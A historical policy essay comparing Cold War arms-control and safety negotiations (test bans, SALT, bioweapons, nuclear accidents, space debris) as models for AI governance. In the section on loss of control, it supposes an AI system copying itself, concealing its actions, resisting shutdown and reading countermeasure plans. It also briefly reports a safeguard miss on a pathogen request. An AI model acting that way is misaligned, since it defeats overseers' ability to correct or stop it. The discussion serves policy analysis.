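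Scoville, who had advised the Western delegation, counted three Soviet political concessions: foreign observers on some flights over Soviet territory, between 15 and 20 foreign-designed control posts on Soviet soil, and the principle of inspection. He concluded that the Soviet Union wanted an agreement and would yield to a sound technical case. The presence of Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat, may also have made political concessions easier for the Soviet delegation.

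Fisk had no such help. According to Jacobson and Stein, he tried desperately to find out whether Washington considered the final design an acceptable risk, but could not get an assurance. He had also suggested a report that set out the strengths and limits of all three designs, but Fedorov would consider only a report with one. The scientists agreed on a design with 170 to 180 posts on land and sea, and the diplomats based their negotiations on it for the next three years. Many of the Western scientists seem not to have realised at the outset that their work would be used this way.

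The technical mandate also kept some subjects off the agenda. When Fedorov asked how many foreigners should work at each post, the Western scientists refused to discuss the question because it was political. The conference also gave little attention to how a government might hide a test, although a shortage of data was probably as important a reason as the delegates' instructions.

### The same experts a year later

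The agreed design relied on measurements from a single underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in 1957 called Rainier. The United States carried out more underground tests in October 1958, and five of them produced useful seismic data. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Fisk explains that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's. They suggested that small explosions would be much harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought.

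Soviet diplomats resisted reopening the question for months. The scientists finally met again in November 1959, with Fisk and Fedorov still leading. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes an argument over how to convert an explosion's yield, *Y*, in kilotons, into its seismic magnitude, *M*:

American formula: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet formula: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

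The two formulas agree for an explosion of about 45 kilotons. For one kiloton, log *Y* is zero, so the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one gives 4.2. This half-point gap was important because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now estimated 25,000, while the Soviet scientists, who had excluded some of the measurements, estimated 3,000.

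The Americans also presented a theory that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The physicist Hans Bethe, who supported arms control, had given a paper at the 1958 conference that claimed to prove such concealment impossible. In 1959 he defended the new theory alongside Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban. Bethe changed his mind against his own political preference, which is some evidence that the Americans based their position on the physics. The Soviet scientists rejected the theory as speculation. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but the records do not show that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

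The 1958 and 1959 meetings both brought together scientists under the same two chairmen, but the first produced an agreed report and the second ended in accusations. These outcomes suggest that the choice of delegates does not decide the result on its own. The American scientists had only broad instructions both times, so the new data probably explain more of the difference. Choosing scientists as delegates in 1958 still had a lasting effect, because it led to a text that Fedorov could later treat as legally binding.

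By 1962 American officials seriously doubted that scientists could remain apolitical in such a setting. They decided to settle the technical questions within their own government first and then have scientists explain the results informally to other delegations. The Soviet Union was also cautious, because its diplomats had been forced to retract positions that Soviet scientists had taken in another technical group.

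By then, newer research had made detection look easier again by reducing the American estimate of the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4 from about 600 to 170. Even so, the treaty the two countries signed with Britain in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but allowed them underground. The Soviet Union still refused compulsory inspections and the United States still insisted on them, so better seismology alone could not have resolved the disagreement.

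### The Surprise Attack Conference

While the Conference of Experts was still meeting, Khrushchev proposed another conference on preventing a surprise attack, and Washington agreed. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), which prepared the American side, expected "discussions (not negotiations)" between experts. The Western countries sent mainly technical specialists. According to TASS's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958), the five Soviet representatives included three generals. Vassily Kuznetsov, the first deputy foreign minister, led them and could speak for the government on much more than military technology.

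The Soviet government had told Washington in advance that measures against surprise attack would be useless without steps towards disarmament. When the conference opened on 10 November, Kuznetsov called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons, the closure of foreign bases and cuts in conventional forces. According to Moscow radio, the chief American delegate, William Foster, described the meeting as one of technical experts, did not mention disarmament, and insisted on speaking of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack, while the Soviet side spoke of "preventing" it. Soviet broadcasts are partisan, but the American preparations support their account of this disagreement.

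The delegates adjourned on 18 December without settling the agenda or choosing a date to meet again. The N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva* reports that Kuznetsov accused the West of using the talks to gather military information. The Western delegations wanted control posts on Soviet territory, which would have helped them gather intelligence as well as warn of an attack.

The mismatch made this failure more likely, but probably did not cause it. The Soviet side had also demanded a political commitment at the start of the Conference of Experts, asking the delegates to accept in advance that testing should end, but it dropped the demand after two days. Tsarapkin was on that delegation too, so the presence of a Soviet diplomat alone cannot explain why Kuznetsov held firm in November. The November demands were also much greater. Western diplomats would almost certainly have refused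 to abolish nuclear weapons and give up their bases in order to begin a discussion about warning systems.

A Western delegation with more authority might still have tried to find out whether a smaller exchange was possible. Moscow had suggested posts at railway junctions, ports and major roads, and aerial photography for 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two alliances in Europe. It made these offers conditional on disarmament, and technical specialists had no power to find out how much disarmament it would require. The Soviet Union might have refused any smaller bargain, but the delegations were poorly suited to finding out.

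### SALT I and the missiles that nobody limited

In 1961 the United States created a separate agency for arms control, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). ACDA led the US side at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, which began in Helsinki in November 1969. Its director, Gerard Smith, formally headed a delegation that also included a representative of the secretary of defence. But Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had the president's confidence, and HISTORY.com's *SALT I negotiations begin* (2009) notes that he was meanwhile negotiating with the Soviet ambassador in Washington.

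One of the main subjects was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), a system that lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. MIRVs can give both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fired everything would destroy only 500 silos. With three per missile, it could destroy all 1,000 silos using 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve.

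ACDA and many in the State Department wanted to limit MIRVs, while the Pentagon and the White House did not want to give up a technology in which the United States was ahead. According to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press), Nixon and Kissinger had already rejected a complete ban on testing and deployment while other officials and outside experts were still arguing for one.

The two governments nevertheless discussed MIRVs. In April 1970 the American delegation offered to ban their testing and deployment if inspectors could visit missile sites. The Soviet Union refused the inspections and proposed a ban on production and deployment but not testing. The United States had been testing MIRVs since 1968 and the Soviet Union had not, so a test ban would have preserved the American lead. The Soviet proposal would have let Moscow catch up, and satellites could not have shown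 whether factories were making the warheads.

The United States began deploying MIRVs that June. In May 1971 Nixon and Kissinger used the private channel to break a deadlock in the wider talks, and Smith learned of the bargain only when it was nearly complete. The agreement that followed in May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, anticipated the complaint that nothing had been done to reduce the offensive threat.

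ACDA's lead poorly explains the failure to limit MIRVs, because the agency favoured limits. Its lead may have helped secure time for work on MIRVs, but the agency could not turn that work into a commitment. The Pentagon's position explains the failure better. It opposed a ban and had a weapon almost ready to deploy, so delay was as useful to it as refusal. But Pentagon officials could not have stopped a determined president from making a more attractive offer.

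White House control best explains the American position in SALT. The State Department's official record of the talks, which draws on Nixon's secret tapes, reinforces the view that he and Kissinger sought to control the negotiations. The private channel also let them bypass the usual interagency process and ignore departments that disagreed. Kissinger had the authority that the Conference of Experts lacked, because he could commit the president, but he worked without most of the delegation's specialists. His 1971 bargain left it unclear whether the freeze would cover missiles on submarines, and the two governments had to settle that later.

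We cannot say that a different American lead would have produced a ban, because the Soviet Union was behind and had good reason to refuse any limit that would keep it there. But the United States never tested whether Moscow would refuse a ban on flight tests without on-site inspections, which supporters of a ban believed American satellites and radars could monitor. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) gives more support to the rival explanation, that superpower interests mattered more than the choice of agency. It argues that the search for a stable nuclear balance cannot explain the course of Cold War arms control, because both superpowers also used arms control to protect their dominance of the international system. On that view, neither ACDA nor the Pentagon decided the main question.

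The White House's choice had drawbacks that its own officials later recognised. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973, sooner than Nixon and Kissinger had expected, and began putting them on missiles larger than the American ones. According to the Defense Department's official history, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles of this kind could have destroyed the most accurate American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Kissinger spent much of 1973 and 1974 seeking limits on the Soviet programme, but by then it was too late for the United States to stop MIRVs before either side deployed them.

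### Naval officers and accidents at sea

At the same Moscow summit in May 1972, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which attracted much less attention. For years, American and Soviet warships had followed each other at close range, and aircraft had flown low over the other side's ships. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS Walker, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A captain in such an encounter might mistake a dangerous manoeuvre for the start of an attack.

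The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the negotiators met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Diplomats took part, but naval officers did most of the negotiating. John Warner, a civilian who helped run the US Navy, headed the American delegation, and admirals headed the Soviet one. The two sides were much better matched than at the Surprise Attack Conference. They knew the same manoeuvres and faced the same risks, and each delegation's leaders could speak for the navy that would have to follow the rules.

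The agreement required ships to avoid hindering the other side's formations and to signal their intentions. It banned crews from simulating attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships. The two navies were to report collisions to each other through naval attachés and meet every year to review what had happened. The agreement thus committed both sides to discussing accidents and misreadings regularly, and the meetings continued through most of the bad periods in relations that followed, including the years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

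The navies' own interests also limited what the officers agreed to. The Soviet delegation wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the American navy wanted to stay free to observe Soviet forces closely, and the final text set no distances. It also left out submerged submarines, whose movements both navies wanted to keep secret. Diplomats less attached to naval operations might have pressed harder on both points, though they might also have failed to reach an agreement.

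The agreement may have succeeded because its subject was narrow. It did not limit the number of ships or weapons, it placed similar burdens on both sides, and a captain could see whether the other side was obeying it. Governments may have been willing to leave the talks to naval officers for these reasons. In September 1971, the two governments agreed to notify each other of accidents involving nuclear weapons, and naval officers did not lead those talks. This suggests that rules about accidents are easier to accept than limits on weapons, whoever negotiates them.

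The objection is probably right about why an agreement was possible. It explains less about what the agreement contained, because someone still had to know which signals a crew would understand and which movements looked like an attack. Choosing officers as negotiators may also have helped keep the subject narrow. Kuznetsov had connected the danger of surprise attack to nuclear disarmament and foreign bases, but the admirals had little reason to raise either when discussing how ships should pass each other. The officers' contribution remains uncertain because no separate team of diplomats tried to negotiate the same rules.

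## Deliberate harm and accident: biological weapons and nuclear safety

The Incidents at Sea Agreement covered dangerous encounters between warships, while other officials negotiated over the missiles some of those ships carried. Governments divide many dangers this way. Diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers handle deliberate harm, and health ministries and safety regulators handle accidents. The division works for most events, but it may fail when an accident happens inside a weapons programme, because safety officials may not know that the programme exists and arms controllers will care more about the programme than about the accident.

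Intent is also harder to apply than it looks, because it can refer to either the research or the release. A laboratory may study a germ for peaceful or hostile reasons, and in either case the germ may escape by accident or someone may release it deliberately.

| | Accidental release | Deliberate release |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful or defensive work | In 1978 smallpox killed a photographer who worked above a university laboratory in Birmingham, England | In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI blamed a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory |
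| Work on weapons | In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk | A government attacks an enemy with germs |

The Birmingham case was clearly a matter for health and safety officials, while a biological attack by a government would be one for soldiers and diplomats. The anthrax letters were a crime, so the police led the investigation while health officials treated the victims. Sverdlovsk is the hardest case because no one could have explained the accident without also explaining the weapons.

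### A treaty about purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Under Article I, a country may not develop, produce or keep any germ or toxin unless a peaceful or protective purpose justifies its type and quantity. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than on a list of forbidden germs, a vaccine factory can legally hold anthrax that would be illegal in a bomb programme, and the ban covers germs that nobody has discovered yet.

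The drawback is that an inspector has to judge a user's purpose. The use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about what the user intends, according to *Trump-Xi Summit*, an article by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

The Biological Weapons Convention requires safety precautions only when a country destroys old stocks. It does not require countries to run laboratories safely or report leaks. A country therefore breaks the treaty by running a secret weapons laboratory, however safe, but not by accidentally releasing anthrax while making a vaccine.

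The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectors. American officials thought Moscow was unlikely to accept on-site checks, according to Cross (2021), and the US negotiator described the result as a "gentleman's agreement". According to the US State Department's history of the treaty, Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone in 1969, and President Nixon renounced such weapons that November. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons in the same treaty until March 1971, and the two superpowers submitted identical drafts that August.

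Members promise to consult one another about problems instead of accepting inspections. They can also complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate, but any of its five permanent members, then including the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation. National interests explain this weakness better than the choice of negotiators, since no delegation could have made the Soviet Union accept foreign inspectors in 1971.

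### Laboratory safety and the health agencies

Laboratory safety developed separately, as a public health subject, because the first victims of an escaped germ are usually laboratory workers and their neighbours. The World Health Organization (WHO) was already running the campaign to eradicate smallpox, and the Birmingham death gave it a strong reason to press governments to destroy their remaining samples or move them to a few secure laboratories. In 1983 the WHO published the first edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, which covers equipment, training and containment. The WHO cannot enforce this guidance or enter a military laboratory without an invitation.

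The WHO later also issued guidance on laboratory biosecurity, by which it meant preventing the theft or misuse of germs. Arms-control officials use the word differently. *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* (Ford, 2019) described the State Department's biosecurity work as making it as hard as possible for terrorists and hostile states to develop biological weapons. A health official and an arms-control official could therefore agree to discuss biosecurity while expecting to discuss different subjects.

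There is a good argument for giving safety and arms control to separate agencies. A laboratory director may report a broken filter to a health agency that wants to prevent the next leak, but hide it from inspectors looking for treaty violations. A single agency responsible for both might receive fewer accident reports. Separating the agencies helps less if the laboratory itself is secret.

### The Sverdlovsk leak

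On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military microbiology site in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and they repeated that claim in March 1980 when the United States used the treaty's consultation clause to ask for an explanation. The United States never took a complaint to the Security Council.

The biologist Matthew Meselson led a team that investigated in the early 1990s and published its results in *Science* in 1994. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from the military site during the day on 2 April. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day. President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged that the military was responsible before the results were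 published.

Neither group of officials had a good way to deal with the leak. Soviet health workers treated the sick and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but the security police confiscated hospital records. The international health rules of the time required governments to report only a few diseases, not including anthrax. Diplomats could ask about a breach of the weapons treaty, but this gave the Soviet government a reason to lie, because admitting the leak meant admitting the programme. Nobody had a procedure for asking only what the doctors needed to know, such as which germ had escaped and how far it had travelled.

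A better division of labour would probably not have produced an honest answer. The Soviet government was hiding a very large illegal programme and would have hidden it from a health agency as well. The gap between the two sets of officials made the lie easier to maintain, but secrecy was the main problem.

Governments later narrowed the gap through both the treaty and international health rules. In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to exchange data, including on unusual outbreaks. Since 2007, revised health rules have required a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event might be an international health emergency, whatever its origin, so a leak from a weapons laboratory could now qualify. The WHO may also ask a government about reports from other sources, but it still depends heavily on what the government chooses to share. In January 2025 the United States gave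 a year's notice that it would leave the WHO.

### Why the US military neglected germs

Officials responsible for defending against deliberate attacks may also neglect some kinds of attack. The US armed forces did little for decades to defend against biological weapons, and then let civilian agencies take the lead. In *American Biodefense* (2014), the political scientist Frank Smith attributes this to the way the services had organised their research, equipment and training around projectiles and explosives. Officers knew little about disease and relied on stereotypes, grouping biological weapons with chemical ones although the two require different defences. Nerve gas can disable a soldier within minutes, while someone who has inhaled anthrax may feel well for days.

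The 1991 Gulf War is among the best evidence of this neglect. American commanders feared that Iraq had anthrax and botulinum toxin, and UN inspectors later confirmed that it did. Yet only about 150,000 of the nearly 700,000 American troops received an anthrax vaccine, and about 8,000 received one against botulinum toxin. They also had no reliable way to detect an attack in time to put on masks.

Smith attributes the Department of Health and Human Services' greater interest in biological defence to its medical understanding of the problem, and considers two rival explanations. If the military had neglected biological defence because the threat was small, the neglect should have ended when intelligence agencies warned of a serious danger, but it continued despite such warnings before the Gulf War. If departments were pursuing larger budgets, the Pentagon should have fought for the billions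 of dollars that Congress provided after the anthrax letters, most of which went to the health department.

Deterrence is a more serious alternative. Commanders could reasonably have relied on the threat of overwhelming retaliation to prevent a germ attack, especially since new vaccines take years to develop. The comparison with the health department is also imperfect, because much of the department's extra money came after an attack on civilians, whom it exists to protect. Even so, Smith's explanation fits the Gulf War better than a lack of concern does, because commanders were worried and still lacked the equipment.

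This resembles Eden's finding that nuclear planners neglected fire. It also suggests that giving the whole subject to a defence ministry is not enough to fill the gap between accident and attack, because the ministry's officers may see disease as outside their profession.

### How the verification protocol failed

In September 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to negotiate a legally binding protocol to strengthen it. Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* explains why this was technically difficult. An army needs tons of a chemical weapon but much less of a biological one, and modern fermentation tanks can grow a militarily useful quantity of germs in days. Advanced drug factories can flush out their tanks and pipes in a few hours and leave no trace. The negotiators therefore aimed to make cheating harder but did not promise to detect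 it.

Under their draft, countries would declare facilities that could be used for weapons work, accept routine visits to them, and allow investigations at short notice if another member suspected a violation. The same rules would apply to every member, so the United States could inspect a Russian or Iranian plant only if it opened its own plants to inspection. Several American departments therefore had a stake in the text.

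The State Department, which had absorbed the separate arms-control agency, ACDA, in 1999, led the delegation. Donald Mahley headed the American team under both Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush. The Defense Department mainly wanted to protect its biodefence research. In September 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad reported in *The New York Times* that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts and planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax, both to learn what an enemy could do. Officials told them that keeping such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol.

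The Commerce Department dealt with the companies that inspectors would visit. Drug and biotechnology firms worried that a visitor might learn a trade secret, such as the strain or growing conditions used to make a medicine. The main American drug manufacturers' association opposed routine visits but was more willing to accept investigations based on specific evidence. Commerce could bring these concerns into the delegation's instructions because it took part in interagency clearance. Few of the clearance papers are public, so it is hard to say how much each department contributed to the outcome.

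The Clinton administration supported a protocol but did not believe the convention was verifiable, according to an admission quoted by the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposed the plan. In spring 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a 210-page compromise. The new Bush administration's interagency review found 37 serious problems with it. In July, Mahley told the other delegations that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. Any of the 56 participating countries could block agreement, and Tóth saw little point in continuing without the United States, which had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

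The anthrax letters that autumn did not change the American position. The State Department office responsible for negotiating arms control helped end the negotiation. Its head, John Bolton, the under secretary for arms control, spoke at the treaty's review conference in November, and before the conference ended the American delegation proposed terminating the negotiators' mandate.

The change of president explains the rejection better than the choice of lead agency does, because the lead agency, the chief negotiator and the companies' objections all stayed the same. This is less conclusive because Clinton never had to accept or reject a finished text, and the doubts of the Defense and Commerce Departments might have led another president to demand large changes. Other countries also had serious disagreements with the draft, so American support would not have guaranteed its adoption.

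### The proposal for AI verification

Dando and Whitby (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, conclude that the two decades after this failure were wasted. In September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly promised the UN General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". According to The Washington Times (2025), he also blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas". The pandemic's origin is disputed, but Trump was proposing to use a weapons treaty to prevent the kind of laboratory accident he blamed for it.

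The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports a rumour in Geneva that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., pressed for the passage late in the drafting of the speech. If so, a health department put verification back on the agenda after arms controllers had avoided it for years. A rumour is poor evidence, though, and the president could have had other reasons.

The arms-control office then took over. In December 2025 its under secretary, Thomas DiNanno, spoke at a 90-minute lunchtime event in Geneva with officials from the departments of war, health and energy. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), listed "What exactly is AI?" as one discussion question. According to The Trench, the officials talked about using AI to complete the treaty's annual reports, screen orders for synthetic DNA and develop vaccines. DiNanno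 returned to verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI, and the United States submitted no working paper. CBW Events (2025), which reports on the treaty's meetings, thought that many aspects were unresolved but that DiNanno's attendance showed high-level political interest.

Specialists disagree about what AI could contribute. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, notes that some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon. Fluegel does not expect AI alone to solve this problem, but values Trump's speech as a political signal, especially since Russia called the idea "brilliant".

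AI could help inspectors search publications, shipping records and other data for signs of a secret programme, but judging purpose would remain difficult. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative described how the AI company Anthropic had tried to identify users with harmful intentions by combining technical signs, such as an interest in pathogens that could cause a pandemic, with the user's institution and location. Anthropic's safeguards still let through one request that might have contributed to a weapon, partly because the research was explicitly about weakening a pathogen.

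Meanwhile, the treaty's members continued a slower negotiation that began after a 2022 review conference. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a clear consensus in February that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up a group on compliance and verification. The United States wanted that group to concentrate on the ban and the duty to destroy stocks, while many other countries wanted a broader scope. Delegates also disagreed about whether to name the WHO among the organisations that a planned scientific advisory body would work with. Only a few of the diplomats present had attended earlier briefings on how scientific advice works.

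By the end of the August session, delegates had provisionally agreed on almost all of the paragraphs about what the verification group might discuss, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United States had raised questions about references to legally binding measures. When that session opened, the only working paper came from Iran and concerned attacks on peaceful laboratories, so Trump's AI system had still not been formally proposed there. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) notes that trade in biological materials and technology remained deeply contested, with five days of negotiation left. Those days begin on 7 December 2026, and if the talks fail, the provisional agreements will not be binding.

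### Reporting a nuclear accident

Governments agreed much faster on what to do after an accident at a nuclear plant. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced it only on 28 April, after a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites, brought government experts together in July. On 26 September its members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

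A government must send a notice if an accident at a listed type of facility releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the material may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The government must immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then provide the information it has about:

- the facility and the likely cause;
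- the amount and type of material released, and its height in the air;
- the weather, and how the release will probably develop;
- radiation measurements and the protective measures that it has taken or planned.

The notice needs to include the cause only so far as it helps others predict how the release will spread, so a government does not have to settle who was to blame before it warns its neighbours. The weakness of this arrangement is that the government of the country where the accident happened judges whether the release could matter abroad.

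The convention's treatment of military accidents is a compromise. It covers every nuclear reactor, including those on submarines, but does not require governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons. They may do so voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would.

An explosion at a Russian missile-testing site near Nyonoksa in August 2019 shows how much this compromise leaves open. DiNanno, then also a State Department official, told a UN committee that it happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. If so, a reactor was involved, but the duty to notify would have depended on whether the release could affect another country. Radiation rose briefly in a nearby Russian city, and Moscow could argue that the duty did not apply.

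The Chernobyl accident explains most of the speed of the 1986 negotiations. The fallout had crossed borders, foreign instruments had detected it, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to repair the country's reputation. The IAEA also helped, because its experts had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in 1985, and the negotiators could work from that text. Chernobyl was a publicly known civilian power station, so admitting the accident was embarrassing but did not expose an illegal weapon, as admitting the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak would have. The contrast between the two cases therefore does not prove that safety officials negotiate better than arms controllers.

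### How far loss of control resembles an accident

Losing control of an AI system is like a laboratory leak or a reactor accident in that the people responsible do not intend the harm. The nuclear convention could therefore be a useful model for the incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to create. A government could report a dangerous failure without admitting a hostile purpose, and a standard form would save time in an emergency.

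The comparison with biological weapons and nuclear accidents fails when an AI system acts against attempts to correct it. Anthrax spores and radioactive dust don't react to officials' efforts to contain them. An AI system might copy itself elsewhere, conceal its actions or resist a shutdown. It could do this without malice, because a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task.

Several parts of a nuclear-style notice would then be difficult to complete. The location might be unknown or keep changing, and a forecast would have to account for how the system might respond to countermeasures. Sending the list of planned protective measures could also be dangerous, because a system with access to the network might read it. A delegation that discusses loss of control probably needs both safety and cyber-defence officials. Nuclear and laboratory safety officials know how to describe an uncontrolled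 release, but cyber-defence officials have more experience with an opponent that adapts.

A government may be unable to tell another country's AI accident from an attack. Swedish scientists could identify Chernobyl's fallout as material from a reactor, but a government that found a foreign AI agent in its power grid might not know whether another state had sent it, criminals had stolen it, or its developers had lost control of it. The developers' government would have to persuade others that it had not intended the intrusion.

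That would be especially hard if the system had been built for military hacking, because reporting the accident would reveal the weapon, as it would have at Sverdlovsk. The nuclear convention partly avoids this problem by requiring notice of reactor accidents and making reports of warhead accidents voluntary. This distinction would be much harder to draw for AI, since the same model may run a company's software and search for flaws in a foreign network.

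## One technology divided between two forums: outer space

Long before AI, governments faced a similar difficulty with space technology, which is dual-use, meaning it has both civil and military uses. A rocket that launches a weather satellite can also carry a warhead, and a spacecraft that can drag a dead satellite out of orbit could do the same to a working one. The United Nations divides discussion of space technology between forums, much as it now separates military from civilian AI. Space agencies and lawyers discuss peaceful uses in Vienna, while arms-control diplomats discuss weapons in Geneva and New York.

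Orbital debris is a good test of this arrangement because collisions, exploding rocket stages and weapons tests all create it, and satellite operators have to avoid the fragments whatever their origin.

### Vienna, Geneva and New York

The civil forum is the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which the UN set up in 1958, a year after the first satellite. It has one subcommittee for science and technology and another for law. On the military side, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is supposed to negotiate treaties, and the General Assembly's First Committee in New York debates and votes on resolutions. The Assembly also sets up temporary working groups.

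| Forum | Usual delegates | Members | Decision rule | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPUOS | Space agency officials and legal advisers | 110 | Consensus | Voluntary guidelines, and treaties until 1979 |
| Conference on Disarmament | Arms-control diplomats | 65 | Consensus | Treaties, but none since 1996 |
| First Committee | Arms-control diplomats | 193 | Majority vote | Non-binding resolutions |
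| Working groups on space security | Mostly arms-control diplomats | Open to all UN members | Consensus | Recommendations |

COPUOS and the Conference on Disarmament both decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The decision rule therefore cannot explain why only COPUOS has agreed on any rules for space in recent decades.

The division has never been complete. Lawyers in COPUOS negotiated much of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, so the civil forum could produce an arms-control rule when both superpowers wanted one. The committee still has an agenda item on keeping space for peaceful purposes, though the United States has long held that arms control is outside its mandate. Some governments also send mixed delegations. The Philippine space agency reports that it joined the country's foreign ministry at talks on an arms race in space in July 2026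 (PhilSA, 2026).

### Debris and the engineers

Objects in low orbit travel at about 17,500 miles per hour. At that speed, a one-kilogram fragment carries as much energy as about seven kilograms of TNT. In *Managing China's Rise in Outer Space*, the former American negotiator Frank Rose (2020) reported about 26,000 tracked objects, of which only 2,218 were active satellites. Another 600,000 or so pieces were too small to track but large enough to do serious damage.

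The main space agencies began coordinating their work on debris through their own technical committee in 1993 and adopted guidelines in 2002. Their engineers knew that leftover fuel often causes old rocket stages to explode, so under the guidelines, operators should empty tanks and discharge batteries at the end of a mission. They should also remove satellites and rocket stages from low orbit within 25 years.

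COPUOS turned this work into seven shorter UN guidelines in 2007. One of them covers weapons tests, although it doesn't mention weapons. It advises governments to avoid deliberately destroying spacecraft if this would create long-lived debris. If a government considers the destruction necessary, it should do it at a low altitude, where the atmosphere soon drags the fragments down.

China had carried out such a test in January 2007, when it fired a missile at one of its own weather satellites, 865 kilometres up. The test created more than 3,000 pieces of debris larger than 10 centimetres, some of which may stay in orbit for hundreds of years. Fragments have passed close to Chinese satellites hundreds of times. According to Rose, this test and an accidental collision between a Russian and an American satellite in 2009 produced about a third of all the debris in low orbit. The COPUOS science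 subcommittee, which includes China, approved the guidelines a month after the test. Delegates had been drafting the guidelines for years, so the test did not prompt them.

After eight years of negotiation, COPUOS adopted 21 broader guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space activities in 2019. They cover national regulation, safe operations, international cooperation and research. Under guideline B.1, governments should share contact details for satellite operators and information about objects in orbit. Under guideline B.4, operators should check for possible collisions throughout a spacecraft's controlled flight. The delegates could not agree on seven other proposals and left them out.

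A June 2026 session of the civil forum ended without an agreed report, and so without an agenda for 2027, according to *COPUOS at a turning point* (2026) by Peter Martinez, who chaired the negotiation of the 2019 guidelines. An expert group failed to agree on how to put B.1 and B.4 into practice, and the working group on sustainability could not settle its work plan. Delegates also argued about the term "developing countries", which the United States had rejected in February. Martinez blames tension between the major space powers, the committee's rapid growth and a shortage of UN money, which cut the session from eight days to seven. Space agencies still sent people, so their presence was not enough to keep the committee working.

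### Debris and the arms controllers

The Conference on Disarmament has had the prevention of an arms race in space on its agenda since the 1980s but has never begun negotiating a treaty. Russia and China proposed one in 2008 and revised it in 2014. Their draft would ban placing weapons in space and using force against other parties' satellites. It would not ban building or testing ground-based anti-satellite missiles, so China could have repeated its 2007 test of one without breaking the treaty. The United States objected to this gap and to the lack of verification measures.

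The United States also had interests to protect. In February 2008 the US military destroyed a failing satellite with a modified missile-defence interceptor. The US government said it wanted to protect people on the ground, while Russia called it a weapons test. A broad ban on anti-satellite weapons could have restricted American missile defences, just as a ban on ground-launched missiles would have restricted China. Each government preferred limits on the other's weapons, and sending different delegates would probably not have changed that.

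A narrower proposal came after Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in November 2021 and the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their spacecraft. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles that fly directly from Earth to a satellite, and it asked the UN to call on others to do the same. The General Assembly agreed that December by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions, according to *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. Of the four countries that had destroyed satellites with such missiles, the United States voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

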